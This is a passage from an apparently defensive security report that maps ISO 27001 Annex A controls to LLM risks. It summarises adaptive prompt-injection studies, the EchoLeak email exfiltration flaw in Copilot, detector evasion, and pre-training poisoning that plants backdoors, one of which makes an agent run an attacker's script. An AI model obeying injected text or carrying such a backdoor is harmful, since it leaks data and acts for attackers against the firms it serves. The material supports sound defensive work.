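| *BrowseSafe++* | GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| *BrowseSafe++* | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% |
| *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* | Average across defences on Qwen3-4B | 21.7% | 41.8% |

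The fixed test would also have misled a firm choosing between suppliers. GPT-5.5 looked safer than Sonnet 5 in that test, but adaptive attacks succeeded against it about twice as often. Both models were harder to manipulate into changing something in an application than into giving a false answer. For Sonnet 5, adaptive attacks succeeded on 7.90% of the goals that required a change and 40.57% of those that required only an answer. On those figures, the contract assistant would be more likely to mislead a reader than to act for an attacker.

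Suppliers publish prompt injection results in the safety reports for new models, and the attack success rates can be very low. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) cites Google DeepMind's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, in which less than 1% of attacks taken from a public competition succeeded against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. These were transfer attacks, which testers take from one setting and replay in another, so the result is little evidence of how well the models resist an attacker who can revise the text.

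Kurakin and colleagues, who also work at Google DeepMind, then attacked Gemini 4 Argon adaptively. They built 100 scenarios in which a model uses tools for one task while an attacker injects text to make it call an unrelated tool. In one, the user books a tutoring session, and the attacker puts text in the booking tool's response to make the model log health readings. An attack counted as successful only if the model called the tool the attacker intended, with almost exactly the intended details. The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and had up to 320 attempts per scenario.

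Gemini 4 Argon held out in 87 scenarios through the first 150 attempts and in 66 through all 320. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which are open-weight models that anyone can download, held out in only one scenario each.

A deployed assistant might do better than this, because Kurakin et al. switched off the defences that Google runs outside its models. They also chose mostly harmless goals, so a model could not reject a request just because it looked dangerous. The results also depended on the attacker's ability. With the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, Gemini 4 Argon resisted the attacks in all 100 scenarios for 150 attempts. A supplier's test result may therefore become outdated as attackers obtain better models, even if the supplier's own model stays the same.

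Checks outside the model have done better than defences inside it, though the evidence is thinner. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which checks an agent's tool calls against a policy. Progent cut average attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack succeeded no more often. However, the adaptive attack was a single hand-written one, and the paper calls the contrast between the two kinds of defence suggestive.

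*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine defence set-ups and more than 20,000 adaptive attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's own code, which checked each response before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The secrets were planted for the test, and code can spot a known secret much more easily than a paraphrased contract.

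### Secure architecture and the Rule of Two

A.8.27 requires an organisation to set principles for engineering secure systems and apply them whenever it develops one. The organisation chooses the principles, so whether the control addresses prompt injection depends on which ones it chooses. An organisation whose principles cover only encrypted connections and network zones can comply in full and remain just as exposed. The control is more useful if the principles require developers to assume that the model will sometimes obey an attacker, because they can then design the assistant so that the attacker gains little when it does.

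David C recommends safeguards in ordinary software that constrain what the system can do. He also passes on a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Under this rule, the contract assistant could access only the sender's contracts, which is the same limit a strict policy under A.8.3 would set.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a design rule for the same problem. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

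- A: it can process untrustworthy input.
- B: it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

Meta says the agent should not run autonomously if the job needs all three. At a minimum, a person or another reliable check must approve what it does.

The contract assistant has all three properties, as does the email assistant in Meta's example. Meta suggests several ways to remove one. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, but its job is to answer customers, and here the attacker is a customer. It could write only to trusted recipients, which fails for the same reason. It could lose access to private data, but then it could not look up an expiry date. The remaining option is for a person to read the draft and check the attachments before approving it. Alternatively, the firm could narrow property B by following David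 C's rule, so that the assistant can reach only private data the sender may already see.

Neither solution removes the whole risk. Meta warns that a user may confirm an action without looking, and OWASP says that people tire quickly when most of the actions they approve are harmless. Meta also excludes less serious results of an injection, such as misinformation in a reply, so the unauthorised two-year extension would remain possible. An agent with properties A and C but no private data could also send a fraudulent message in the firm's name.

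A.8.27 therefore maps partially to prompt injection, if the firm's principles limit what an assistant can do while it handles outside text. These limits reduce the damage an injection can do. Even in a well-designed system, the model may still follow an attacker's instruction, and the test results above suggest that a persistent attacker will often find an instruction that works.

OWASP arranges its recommendations in seven layers, from training the model to granting permissions only when needed, and considers none of them sufficient alone. The table lists some of its main measures and pairs each with an Annex A control under which the firm could document and run it.

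| Measure | How it works | Control that could hold it | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input segregation | Developers place outside text between markers that are hard to forge and tell the model to treat it as data | A.8.27 for the design, A.8.28 for the code | The model may follow the marked text anyway |
| Rule of Two | The agent lacks one of the three properties, or someone approves its actions | A.8.27 as a principle, A.8.26 as a requirement | Smaller harms and careless approvals |
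| Data-flow control, as in CaMeL | Labels and policies restrict where each piece of data can go | A.8.27 | Misleading text in a permitted reply |
| Least privilege | The agent has only the rights that its current task needs | A.8.3 and the other access controls | Harm within those rights |
| Automated oversight | Software looks for suspicious actions, such as a summariser sending a thousand emails | A.8.16 | Whatever happens before it reacts |
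| Anomalous-input handling | Software flags input that differs greatly from what the model normally receives | None, so the firm adds its own | Attacks that resemble normal input |

OWASP lists anomalous-input handling as "Not covered yet in ISO/IEC standards". This entry predates ISO/IEC 27090, a standard on security threats to AI systems, so it may no longer hold for ISO/IEC standards as a whole, but it still looks right for Annex A. The closest control is A.8.16, which covers monitoring networks, systems and applications for anomalous behaviour. This monitoring may miss anomalous inputs, because the assistant may process thousands of strange but harmless emails without misbehaving.

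### Requirements, testing and monitoring

A.8.26 calls for the organisation to identify, specify and approve security requirements when it develops or buys an application. A written requirement makes a design rule binding on a particular project, although it does not itself close an attack route. "While handling outside mail, the assistant can open only the sender's contracts" is specific enough to build and test, whereas "The assistant must resist prompt injection" is not. When buying a model, the firm can also require the supplier, under this control, to provide adaptive test results and state how many attempts the attacker had.

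In NIST IR 8477's terms, A.8.26 (application security requirements) "precedes" the protection against prompt injection. A firm that recorded it as a separate defence would count the same safeguard twice, once as a requirement and again as the design built to meet it.

A.8.29, on security testing during development and acceptance, has a similar supporting role. OWASP's AI Exchange includes injection attempts among the tests it recommends for AI development. Without them, the firm could run every conventional test and learn nothing about the hidden line. Testing only finds weaknesses, which somebody then has to fix. The tests also need an attacker who adapts, since GPT-5.5 would have passed more than 99% of tests using the fixed attacks in *BrowseSafe++*.

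Monitoring under A.8.16 does more because it can interrupt an attack in progress. David C expects attackers to need several tries, so failed tool calls may give an early warning. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, attackers broke 13 of Gemini 4 Argon's scenarios within 150 attempts and another 21 by the 320th. If the firm noticed a customer's 50th oddly worded email and blocked the address, it would deny the attacker most of those attempts.

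If the firm rents a widely available model, an attacker can avoid this kind of detection by renting the same model, refining the text in private and sending the firm one email. The monitor can then catch the attack only when the assistant tries to send competitors' contracts to a customer. An alert at that point helps only if the system holds the message, because nobody can reliably recall a sent email.

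A.8.16 therefore partially maps to prompt injection, provided that the firm monitors the assistant's tool calls and can stop them. OWASP judges that ISO/IEC 27002's guidance on A.8.15 and A.8.16 fully covers the monitoring of AI use, but adds that the guidance gives no details on the patterns typical of AI attacks. The firm has to supply those details itself.

### Malware protection, web filtering and input validation

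As noted earlier, mapping prompt injection to A.8.7 on malware is forced because a sentence in ordinary English is not a malicious program. Input validation under A.8.28 fails for a related reason. Developers can validate a customer number by checking its type, length and characters, but a customer's email has no fixed format to check against. The hidden line uses permitted characters, is a reasonable length and could be a legitimate request in another context. Code that rejected every email containing an instruction would reject most business mail, including "please send me a copy of our agreement".

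Blocking known phrases doesn't solve prompt injection. David C advises caution about such lists, since an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors, which are models trained to recognise injections. Adaptive attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts did not look harmful, so a detector could catch them only by also flagging a lot of legitimate mail.

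Some input cleaning is still worthwhile. OWASP recommends removing invisible characters and text in the same colour as its background, which would remove the hidden line. The attacker would then have to write it visibly, perhaps deep in a long quoted thread that nobody reads. So this part of A.8.28 blocks white-on-white text but not other routes for injection. This partial protection is one reason to call input validation *largely* rather than wholly forced.

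Both mappings can reasonably be called partial. Malware protection exists to stop hostile content from entering through channels such as email, and text that takes over an assistant is effectively hostile content, even if it isn't technically malware. Firms already have staff, budgets and procedures for scanning mail, and an injection detector fits in with these. Detectors also stop real attacks. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a public challenge in which participants repeatedly revised their attempts to make an email assistant send an unauthorised message. Detectors blocked many submissions that had already caused the model to make the tool call the attacker wanted. Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors have practical value against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers.

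These findings are compatible with the poor results above because the two measure different things. *LLMail-Inject* counts how many messages a detector blocks, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one to get through. A detector that stops nine attempts in ten is useful against someone who sends the same line to a thousand firms, but much less useful against someone determined to get this firm's contracts.

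A prompt injection detector is worth having, but A.8.7 as firms normally operate it doesn't require one. A firm can meet the control with up-to-date antivirus software and annual awareness training. If the firm's malware policy explicitly covers text aimed at AI systems, and it runs a detector to enforce that policy, A.8.7 maps partially to prompt injection. Otherwise, it is clearer to list the detector in the Statement of Applicability as the firm's own control, which clause 6.1.3 allows. An auditor would then ask to see the detector instead of the antivirus logs.

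Validation is much more useful on the model's output than on its input, because the output has a structure to check. The assistant's request to send an email has a recipient field and a list of attachments, so ordinary code can check that every attachment belongs to the recipient. This check is an application of A.8.28.

A.8.23 (web filtering) requires the organisation to manage access to external websites to reduce exposure to malicious content. It partially addresses prompt injection for an assistant that browses the web, but has no effect on instructions that arrive by email. A filter can block known malicious sites, and a short list of approved sites would exclude most places where a stranger could leave instructions. An attacker could still compromise an approved site or post on one that accepts comments. Filtering may also stop stolen data from being sent to an unapproved address, if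 the assistant's traffic passes through the filter.

### The Copilot flaw of 2025

In June 2025 Microsoft published an advisory on CVE-2025-32711, a critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software. According to the advisory, an unauthorised attacker could use "AI command injection" to disclose information over a network. The security company Aim Security, which had reported the flaw and named it EchoLeak, showed that an email could trigger it without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

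The route resembles the one in the contract assistant. An outsider sends an email containing instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, the model draws on the email, follows the instructions and exposes information that the employee is allowed to read. Copilot had all three of Meta's properties, since it read outside mail, had access to internal files and could cause data to leave the organisation.

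Most of the technological controls could have done little to protect a certified customer. A malware scanner would have found no malicious program in the email. The customer's secure coding and security testing applied to its own software, but the flaw was in Microsoft's. Web filtering could have helped only if the data left through an address the customer blocked, and monitoring could at best have revealed the leak as it happened or afterwards.

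The customer had more influence over what Copilot could reach. When buying the product, the customer could have required under A.8.26 that text from outside senders never share a session with confidential files, and might have learned that Copilot could not meet this requirement. Under A.8.27, it could have kept its most sensitive documents away from any assistant that reads outside mail. Tighter file permissions under A.8.3 would have reduced what a successful attack exposed, because Copilot works with the rights of the employee using it.

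Installing updates promptly under A.8.8, which covers the management of technical vulnerabilities, did not shorten a customer's exposure to this flaw. The flaw had a CVE number, but only Microsoft could repair it.

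## Which controls address data poisoning and the AI supply chain?

Annex A has good controls against unauthorised changes to a model or its data. They do little about false or hostile content that arrives by a route the organisation has approved, which is often the easier way in for an outsider.

Data poisoning means tampering with the data that a model learns from or retrieves, to change the model's behaviour. OWASP lists it as LLM05:2026, Data and Model Poisoning. LLM04:2026, Supply Chain, covers what a firm obtains from others to build its application, such as models, datasets and software libraries. The two overlap because a firm that downloads a model trained on poisoned data has both problems. According to Invicti, the 2026 supply chain entry includes failures of trust in such artefacts, and the poisoning entry now covers subverted fine-tuning.

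*Development-time threats*, part of OWASP's AI Exchange, divides poisoning by its effect. Sabotage makes a model give bad results for ordinary inputs, so people tend to notice it. A backdoor makes the model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears, such as an odd phrase. Testers rarely happen to type the trigger, and nobody can find it by reading the model's parameters, the numbers set during training.

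### Where poison can enter

In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from a vast collection, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning is a later, much smaller round of training on chosen examples. Once the model is in use, poisoned data can also reach it through the retrieval store or through saved memory, the notes that some agents keep between sessions.

| Point of entry | How poison gets in | Who controls it |
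|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | An attacker publishes text where a web crawler will collect it | The model's supplier |
| Fine-tuning data | A contractor, user or insider contributes bad examples | Whoever does the fine-tuning, which may be the supplier or the firm under audit |
| Third-party model files | Someone poisons the model before release, or swaps the file afterwards | The publisher until release, then the firm that chooses and loads the file |
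| Retrieval store | Someone gets a false document filed | The firm under audit |
| Saved memory | An email leads the agent to save a false note | The firm under audit, though the supplier may host the memory |

The firm with the contract assistant rents its model, so it controls only the contract store and any memory feature it switches on, and can only ask the provider about the rest. If it downloaded an open-weight model, it could check the file and test the model for as long as it liked, but it still could not change what the model had learned.

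OWASP argues that a retrieval store needs the same protection as training data, because both affect the model's behaviour. The store is the easier target. A training document is one of millions that each change the parameters slightly, whereas a retrieved passage goes straight into the context window, so one false contract is enough to mislead the model if the search returns it.

### How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

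*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. If that were true, large models would be safer, because the attacker would have to write more text as the training set grows. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

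They trained 72 models from scratch, including repeat runs, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The larger models were trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that had learned the backdoor would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

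The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but at none with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, so the larger amount of clean text did not prevent the backdoor.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger accompanied them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of harmless ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

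These backdoors were narrow, and a model that writes gibberish is more likely to disrupt work than to expose data. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they continued training on clean text, one of their backdoors slowly weakened.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) addresses both limits. Hu, Hu and colleagues poisoned only the pre-training data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then trained each on clean data to act as a command-line agent. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's address. One trigger was a string of rare punctuation. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's request without the attacker doing anything.

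At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents, the largest model responded to the path trigger on 92.7% of test prompts and to the rare string on 10.5%. Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. With only 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts, though this figure comes from a single training run. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on general ability, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the backdoor.

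The figure of 250 is therefore not a universal threshold. An attacker may need far more documents to trigger a damaging action reliably than to produce gibberish. Both studies also used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The attack grew stronger with model size in Hu and colleagues' tests, and they expect large models to be at least as vulnerable, but nobody has published a test at that scale.

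By contrast, an attacker who wants to degrade a model in general has to corrupt more text as the training set grows, which leaves more for a reviewer to find. This follows from *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026), which measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text as larger shares of their training text were corrupted. The damage grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share.

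### Why sampling misses a small number of documents

Many security controls rely on samples. A reviewer checks some of the records and infers the state of the others, which works when the problem affects a steady share of them. If a training set contains N documents, of which k are poisoned, and a reviewer reads n at random, the chance of seeing at least one poisoned document is about:

1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ

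The table applies this to the smallest and largest models in Souly and colleagues' main tests, assuming an average of 1,000 tokens per document.

| Documents in the training set | Poisoned documents | Chance that a sample of 10,000 includes one |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 250 | 19% |
| 260 million | 250 | 1% |
| 260 million | 260,000 (0.1%) | Over 99.9% |

When an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, a random sample of a given size is less likely to include one as the training set grows. A reviewer would have to read about 3.1 million documents to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 250 poisoned documents in the largest set. If the attacker instead had to poison 0.1% of the documents, the same sample size would work for a training set of any size.

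The reviewer must also recognise that a document is poisoned. Random tokens are easy to spot, but Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was ordinary technical prose. In one example, a note about a routine software fix mentions that a certain path now triggers the attacker's command. Documents that stated the rule this way worked much better than imitation chat transcripts that demonstrated it, which reached only 3.2% with the path trigger.

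An automated filter can check every document, which avoids the sampling problem, but it has to catch nearly all the poisoned ones. A filter that removes 90% of 250 poisoned documents leaves 25, probably too few for the attack to work. But an attacker who expects the filter can publish 2,500, and 250 will still get through.

Current filters also select for format without checking whether content is correct, according to Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. They studied tools that opponents of AI use against web crawlers. One of them, Poison Fountain, serves code that looks normal but is often wrong. Of the samples, 66.5% contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic, yet 93.6% of all samples passed a public filter for training code, compared with 95.0% of genuine code. Another kind of tool traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Adding a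 full stop to the end of each paragraph raised the share of its text that survived filtering from 16.4% to 91.9%.

Some of this output has already reached the collections that developers train on. Zhang and colleagues found 564 such documents in Common Crawl, a widely used public archive of web pages, and one in FineWeb, a released training dataset. This does not show that any model has a backdoor. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) identifies public discussion pages as another way to get poisoned text into training data, since a stranger can post there without owning or breaking into the site.

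Fine-tuning datasets are smaller, which makes them easier to check. If the firm fine-tunes a model on 2,000 of its own past replies, its staff can read every one. Automated screening is a poor substitute, even for fine-tuning data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language model acting as judge on examples from many contributors, and most configurations found none of the poisoned examples. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) also reports poisoning that can survive defences applied to the data.

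### Inventory and supplier controls

The inventory under A.5.9, which names an owner for each asset, has to come first, although it doesn't block any poisoning route itself. The firm probably already lists the assistant as one application. To manage poisoning, it needs separate entries for the model and its version, the embedding model, the system prompt, the contract store, any saved memory and any fine-tuning data. OWASP also includes test data and the records of how a model was developed.

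The five supplier controls divide the work as follows for the contract assistant:

- Under A.5.19 (supplier relationships), the firm assesses the risks of depending on the model's supplier.
- Under A.5.20 (supplier agreements), it puts its security requirements into the contract.
- Under A.5.21 (the technology supply chain), it looks behind the supplier to the base model, the data and the hosting company.
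- Under A.5.22 (monitoring and change of supplier services), it reviews the supplier regularly and manages changes such as a new model version.
- Under A.5.23 (cloud services), it sets rules for adopting, using and leaving the hosted service.

A.5.21 is the control most relevant to poisoning. As summarised in TheArtOfService's *ISO 27002:2022*, the guidance includes asking product suppliers which software components they use, getting assurance that critical components can be traced to their origin, and checking hashes or digital signatures to confirm that components are genuine. It also includes seeking assurance that products have no unexpected features. A backdoor is an unexpected feature, but even a supplier who filters and tests carefully can't prove that its model has none.

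ISMS.online's *Purpose of Control 5.21* explains that organisations should check that a supplier is reputable and write its security obligations into an agreement, rather than closely inspect its work. This is reasonable for most software, because a reputable supplier knows what its own programmers wrote, but a model's supplier neither wrote nor read most of its training data.

Supplier controls map clearly to a swapped model file, if the firm checks the publisher's signature before loading it. They map partially to harmful changes in a hosted model, because the firm can require notice of changes and retest the model. They barely map to a backdoor planted through public web pages, because the firm could assess the supplier, sign a strong contract and review it every year, and the poisoned pages would still be in the training data.

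OWASP similarly judges that A.5.19 to A.5.23, together with A.8.30 on outsourced development, fully cover AI supply chain management except for data provenance, meaning where data came from and what happened to it on the way. Firms that want more detail on their suppliers' suppliers can use ISO/IEC 27036-3, which iTeh's *Cybersecurity* describes as a guide to gaining visibility into supply chains with several layers.

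### What to ask a model supplier

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. When someone discovers a flaw in a library, every firm with such a list can look up whether it is affected. An AI bill of materials extends the idea to models and datasets, and some suppliers give similar information in a "model card". A customer can reasonably ask for:

- a fixed name for each model version, and notice before the supplier changes or withdraws it
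- a bill of materials for the model, with its version, the base model it came from, any later fine-tuning and the software it depends on
- a bill of materials for the data, with the main sources, when the supplier collected them, how it processed them and who could alter them
- hashes and signatures for any files the customer downloads
- an account of how the supplier screens its training data and tests for backdoors
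- prompt notice if the supplier discovers that a model or dataset was compromised
- a clear answer on whether the customer's own emails and documents become training data.

The bills of materials are most useful after someone discovers a problem. If researchers find a backdoor in a popular base model, the firm can check in minutes whether its assistant is derived from that model. The bills are less useful for deciding whether a model is safe today. The firm can infer from an entry such as "web pages from Common Crawl, 2025" that strangers could have contributed text, but that was already likely.

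A customer can't reasonably expect a list of every training document or a guarantee that none is poisoned. Suppliers often regard the details as trade secrets, and the customer could not inspect 260 million documents anyway. OWASP warns that supply chain management depends on accurate and complete records, and a supplier can unknowingly pass on a false claim from further up the chain.

A small firm on standard terms may get only some of these items. It should record what the supplier refused to provide, so the risk owner can consider this when deciding whether to accept the residual risk. The firm can also limit what a compromised model could do, which Hu and colleagues consider more practical than relying on clean training data. A backdoored assistant would send contracts through the same email tool as one that obeyed a hidden instruction, so the limits that A.8.27 can impose for prompt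 injection also apply here.

### Controls on unauthorised change

Several technological controls are much stronger because they protect things the firm holds. Under A.8.4, the firm manages who can read and change source code, development tools and software libraries. For the contract assistant, this includes the program that splits contracts into passages and indexes them. An intruder who could edit that program could alter the bank details in every passage it produces, and restricting write access clearly addresses this attack. The contracts are not source code, so the firm has to protect them with its access controls.

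A.8.9 covers the configuration of hardware, software, services and networks. The firm would record the model version, the system prompt, the search settings and the folders that the program indexes, and monitor them for changes. It would then find out if someone added a folder that everyone in the company can write to.

A.8.32 requires change management for information systems, so a new model or a newly indexed folder should be approved and tested before use. A supplier can change a hosted model without any action by the firm, and OWASP lists silent model updates among the risks of using outside providers. The firm can reduce this risk by selecting a fixed version where the supplier offers one and putting every move to a newer version through change management.

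Under A.8.31, the organisation separates its development, test and production environments. Suppose a tester creates 50 contracts with invented prices to try out the search. If the test system uses the production document store, the assistant may quote those prices to a customer. Separating the environments prevents this. OWASP calls the control only a partial match for AI development because developers work with real and often sensitive data. Access within the development environment therefore also needs limits.

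#### Signatures

A.8.24 requires rules for using cryptography, and the relevant use here is signing. The publisher computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the file changes, and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the file is the one the publisher released. The control therefore maps clearly to tampering in transit or in storage.

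A signature only proves where a file came from and that it has not changed since it was signed. If a publisher unknowingly trained its model on poisoned data, the signature will still be valid. OWASP notes that configuration files, vocabulary files and the code that runs the model can each change its behaviour, so the signature must cover these as well as the model's parameters.

Some datasets contain web addresses instead of the content itself, so signing the dataset does not protect the pages it points to. Earlier research cited by Zhang and colleagues found that an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of either of two large image datasets for about $60 by buying expired domains that the datasets still referred to. Storing a hash of each item with its address would expose such a substitution.

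#### Rollback

A.8.13 requires backups and regular tests of them, so if someone tampers with the contract store, the firm can restore an earlier copy. This is a partial mapping because restoring a backup repairs the damage but does not prevent it, and the firm needs to know when the tampering began. If a false document arrived in March, last week's backup would contain it too, and restoring February's would also remove every genuine contract filed since.

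Rollback is harder for a trained model. In Souly and colleagues' main tests, the poisoned documents were spread throughout training, so a copy saved late in training would already have been trained on many of them. A developer might have to remove the documents and retrain from the start. A firm that rents its model can only switch to an earlier version, provided the supplier still offers one and it isn't poisoned.

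Developers can also try to repair a poisoned model, but repair can itself do damage. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) applied eight repair methods to small image classifiers that had no working backdoor. Seven lowered accuracy by an average of 0.13 to 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth usually ruined the model. These figures won't carry over to language models, which are very different from image classifiers, but they give some reason to test a repair on a clean model before using it as a precaution.

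### Why A.8.33 is a forced match for training data

A.8.33 requires an organisation to select, protect and manage test information appropriately. In the standard, test information is what developers use to check that software works, so the control is a poor match for data poisoning, even though people who build models often talk about "training and test data". High Table's *ISO 27001:2022 Annex A 8.33 Test Information* says the control exists to keep testing relevant and to protect operational information used in tests. ISMS.online likewise describes the control's aims as confidentiality and reliable results.

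Even full compliance with A.8.33 would not protect the dataset the firm uses to fine-tune its model. The firm could remove customers' names from the contracts it copies into the test system, record who approved each copy and delete the copies afterwards, but none of these steps would affect 250 poisoned examples that a contractor had planted in the fine-tuning dataset.

There is a better argument for mapping the control to the data the firm uses to evaluate a model. If an attacker could alter the evaluation set, a sabotaged model might pass. Selecting and protecting that set carefully would help the firm notice sabotage, so the mapping is partial for evaluation data. It does not extend to backdoors, because even a well-protected evaluation set is unlikely to contain the trigger.

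### A false contract in the store

The firm has a signed agreement with a cleaning company that lets the firm leave with one month's notice. The cleaning company emails what it describes as a copy for the firm's records, but the notice period in this copy is twelve months. An employee who is allowed to add contracts saves the file in the usual folder, and the program indexes it correctly. When a manager asks the assistant how to end the agreement, the search returns the notice clause from the emailed copy, and the assistant answers that the firm must give twelve months' notice.

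The document contains no instructions to the model, so a prompt injection detector has nothing to detect. The assistant also reported its source accurately. The table compares how each control handles unauthorised change with what happens in this case.

| Control | Against unauthorised change | With the emailed contract |
|---|---|---|
| A.5.9 Inventory | Identifies what the firm must protect | The store is on the list and has an owner |
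| A.5.19 and A.5.20 Suppliers | Set security terms for suppliers | The cleaning company has signed them |
| A.8.4 Source code | Keeps intruders from editing the indexing program | Nobody has edited it |
| A.8.9 Configuration | Reveals an unapproved setting | Every setting is as approved |
| A.8.13 Backup | Allows the firm to restore an earlier copy | The backup includes the false contract |
| A.8.24 Cryptography | Exposes a file that someone changed after signing | The file is exactly what the company sent |
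| A.8.31 Separate environments | Keeps test documents out of the live store | The contract arrived by the live route |
| A.8.32 Change management | Stops an unapproved change to the system | Filing a contract is routine work |

The firm passes on every row and still gets the wrong answer. For this route, all of these mappings are forced.

False documents were a records management problem before AI, but an assistant can make them more harmful. An employee who opened the folder would probably see two versions of the agreement and ask why. The assistant may retrieve a single passage without the document around it, and it can act on the answer by sending an email. OWASP treats false information as a security issue only if someone planted it, not if it got in by accident. The consequence is the same for the manager who needs to leave the contract, and the same added controls address both cases.

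#### Provenance, trust levels and review

The firm could add three controls of its own to its Statement of Applicability. The first is a provenance record for each document, listing the sender, the date, how it arrived, its hash, who filed it and which document it replaces. With this record, the firm can find everything else the cleaning company sent and remove one bad document without restoring the whole store, although it can't tell from the record that the notice period is false.

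The firm can use that record to assign each document a trust level. It might label a contract as "signed original" or "unchecked copy", and have the search program return only signed originals when someone asks about terms. Ordinary code should apply this rule before any text reaches the model, because a model told to prefer trusted documents may not do so. The labels fit within Annex A, where A.5.12 requires the organisation to classify information by its need for integrity as well as confidentiality, and A.5.13 covers labelling. Many firms classify only by secrecy, with levels such as "internal" and "confidential", so they would have to add a second scale for integrity.

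Review before indexing is the control that catches false content. Someone who knows the deal compares the parties, dates, price and notice period with the signed agreement, and only then marks the document as trusted. The reviewer should not be the person who filed the document, in line with A.5.3 on segregation of duties. ISMS Directory's *ISO 27001:2022 Annex A Controls* gives the purpose of A.5.3 as reducing opportunities for unauthorised or unintentional changes. The reviewer could also find stored injections if they see the extracted text that the model will read, not just the page on screen.

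Checking 30 new contracts a week at ten minutes each would take five hours. The firm can reduce this with a program that compares two versions and highlights the differences. For the existing contracts, it can label them all as unchecked and start with the ones that the assistant retrieves most often. It should not check only a random sample, because if one contract in a store of 20,000 is false, a sample of 200 has a 1% chance of including it.

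With these controls in place, the emailed copy stays unchecked, so the search ignores it and the assistant finds the one-month notice period in the signed original. Some risk remains because a reviewer can be careless or dishonest, and some documents, such as a new supplier's price list, have no signed original to compare with.

Saved memory needs similar controls but is harder to review because the assistant, not an employee, writes the notes. Suppose a customer emails to say its bank details have changed. The assistant may save the new details as fact and use them months later, when nobody remembers the email. The firm could have the application label every note with its source, delete notes from outside mail after a set period, and require a person to confirm any note about payments or contract terms before the assistant can use it.

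## Which controls address improper output handling?

Improper output handling (LLM10:2026) is the risk that Annex A addresses best. The flaw is in ordinary code around the model, and developers were fixing the same flaw in web applications long before language models existed. A.8.28 (secure coding) and A.8.29 (security testing) require the kind of work that fixes it. A firm can still miss the flaw if its developers don't treat the model's output as untrusted.

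### How text becomes a command

Improper output handling means passing a model's output to another program without checking or encoding it first. The output has no effect until another program interprets it. A browser may treat part of the text as page markup, a database may run it as a query, and a shell (a program that runs typed commands) may run it as a command.

Suppose that employees review the contract assistant's drafts on an internal web page, and that the model outputs this sentence:

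`The notice period is <b>one month</b>.`

In HTML, `<b>` starts bold type. If the application inserts the sentence into the page unchanged, the browser hides the tags and shows "one month" in bold. If the application encodes the sentence first, it replaces each `<` with `&lt;` and each `>` with `&gt;`. The browser displays these codes as angle brackets, so the employee sees the tags and nothing is bold.

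A browser that renders the formatting in a model's output may also run code in that output, with the access of the employee viewing the page. A customer could exploit this by sending an email containing the code and asking the assistant to quote it.

Encoding works even if an attacker fully controls the model's output. Respan explains that it works because a browser can distinguish markup from text, so developers have a reliable fix here that they lack for prompt injection.

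### A remedy for each destination

The right fix depends on which program receives the output. The table draws mainly on OWASP's 2025 entry and *LLM05*, an online tutorial on the same risk.

| Where the output goes | What can go wrong | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A web page | The browser runs code in the output | Encode for HTML, and set a content security policy that limits what the page may run or load |
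| A database query, as one value | The value changes the query | Use a parameterised query |
| A database, as a whole query | The query deletes data or reads too much | Allow only approved kinds of query, through an account with minimal rights |
| A shell | The output includes an extra command | Allow only listed commands, pass their arguments separately and run them in a sandbox |
| A web address that the server fetches | The server contacts an internal system for the attacker | Allow only approved hosts and block private addresses |
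| A file path | The program opens a file outside the intended folder | Check that the final path is inside the folder |

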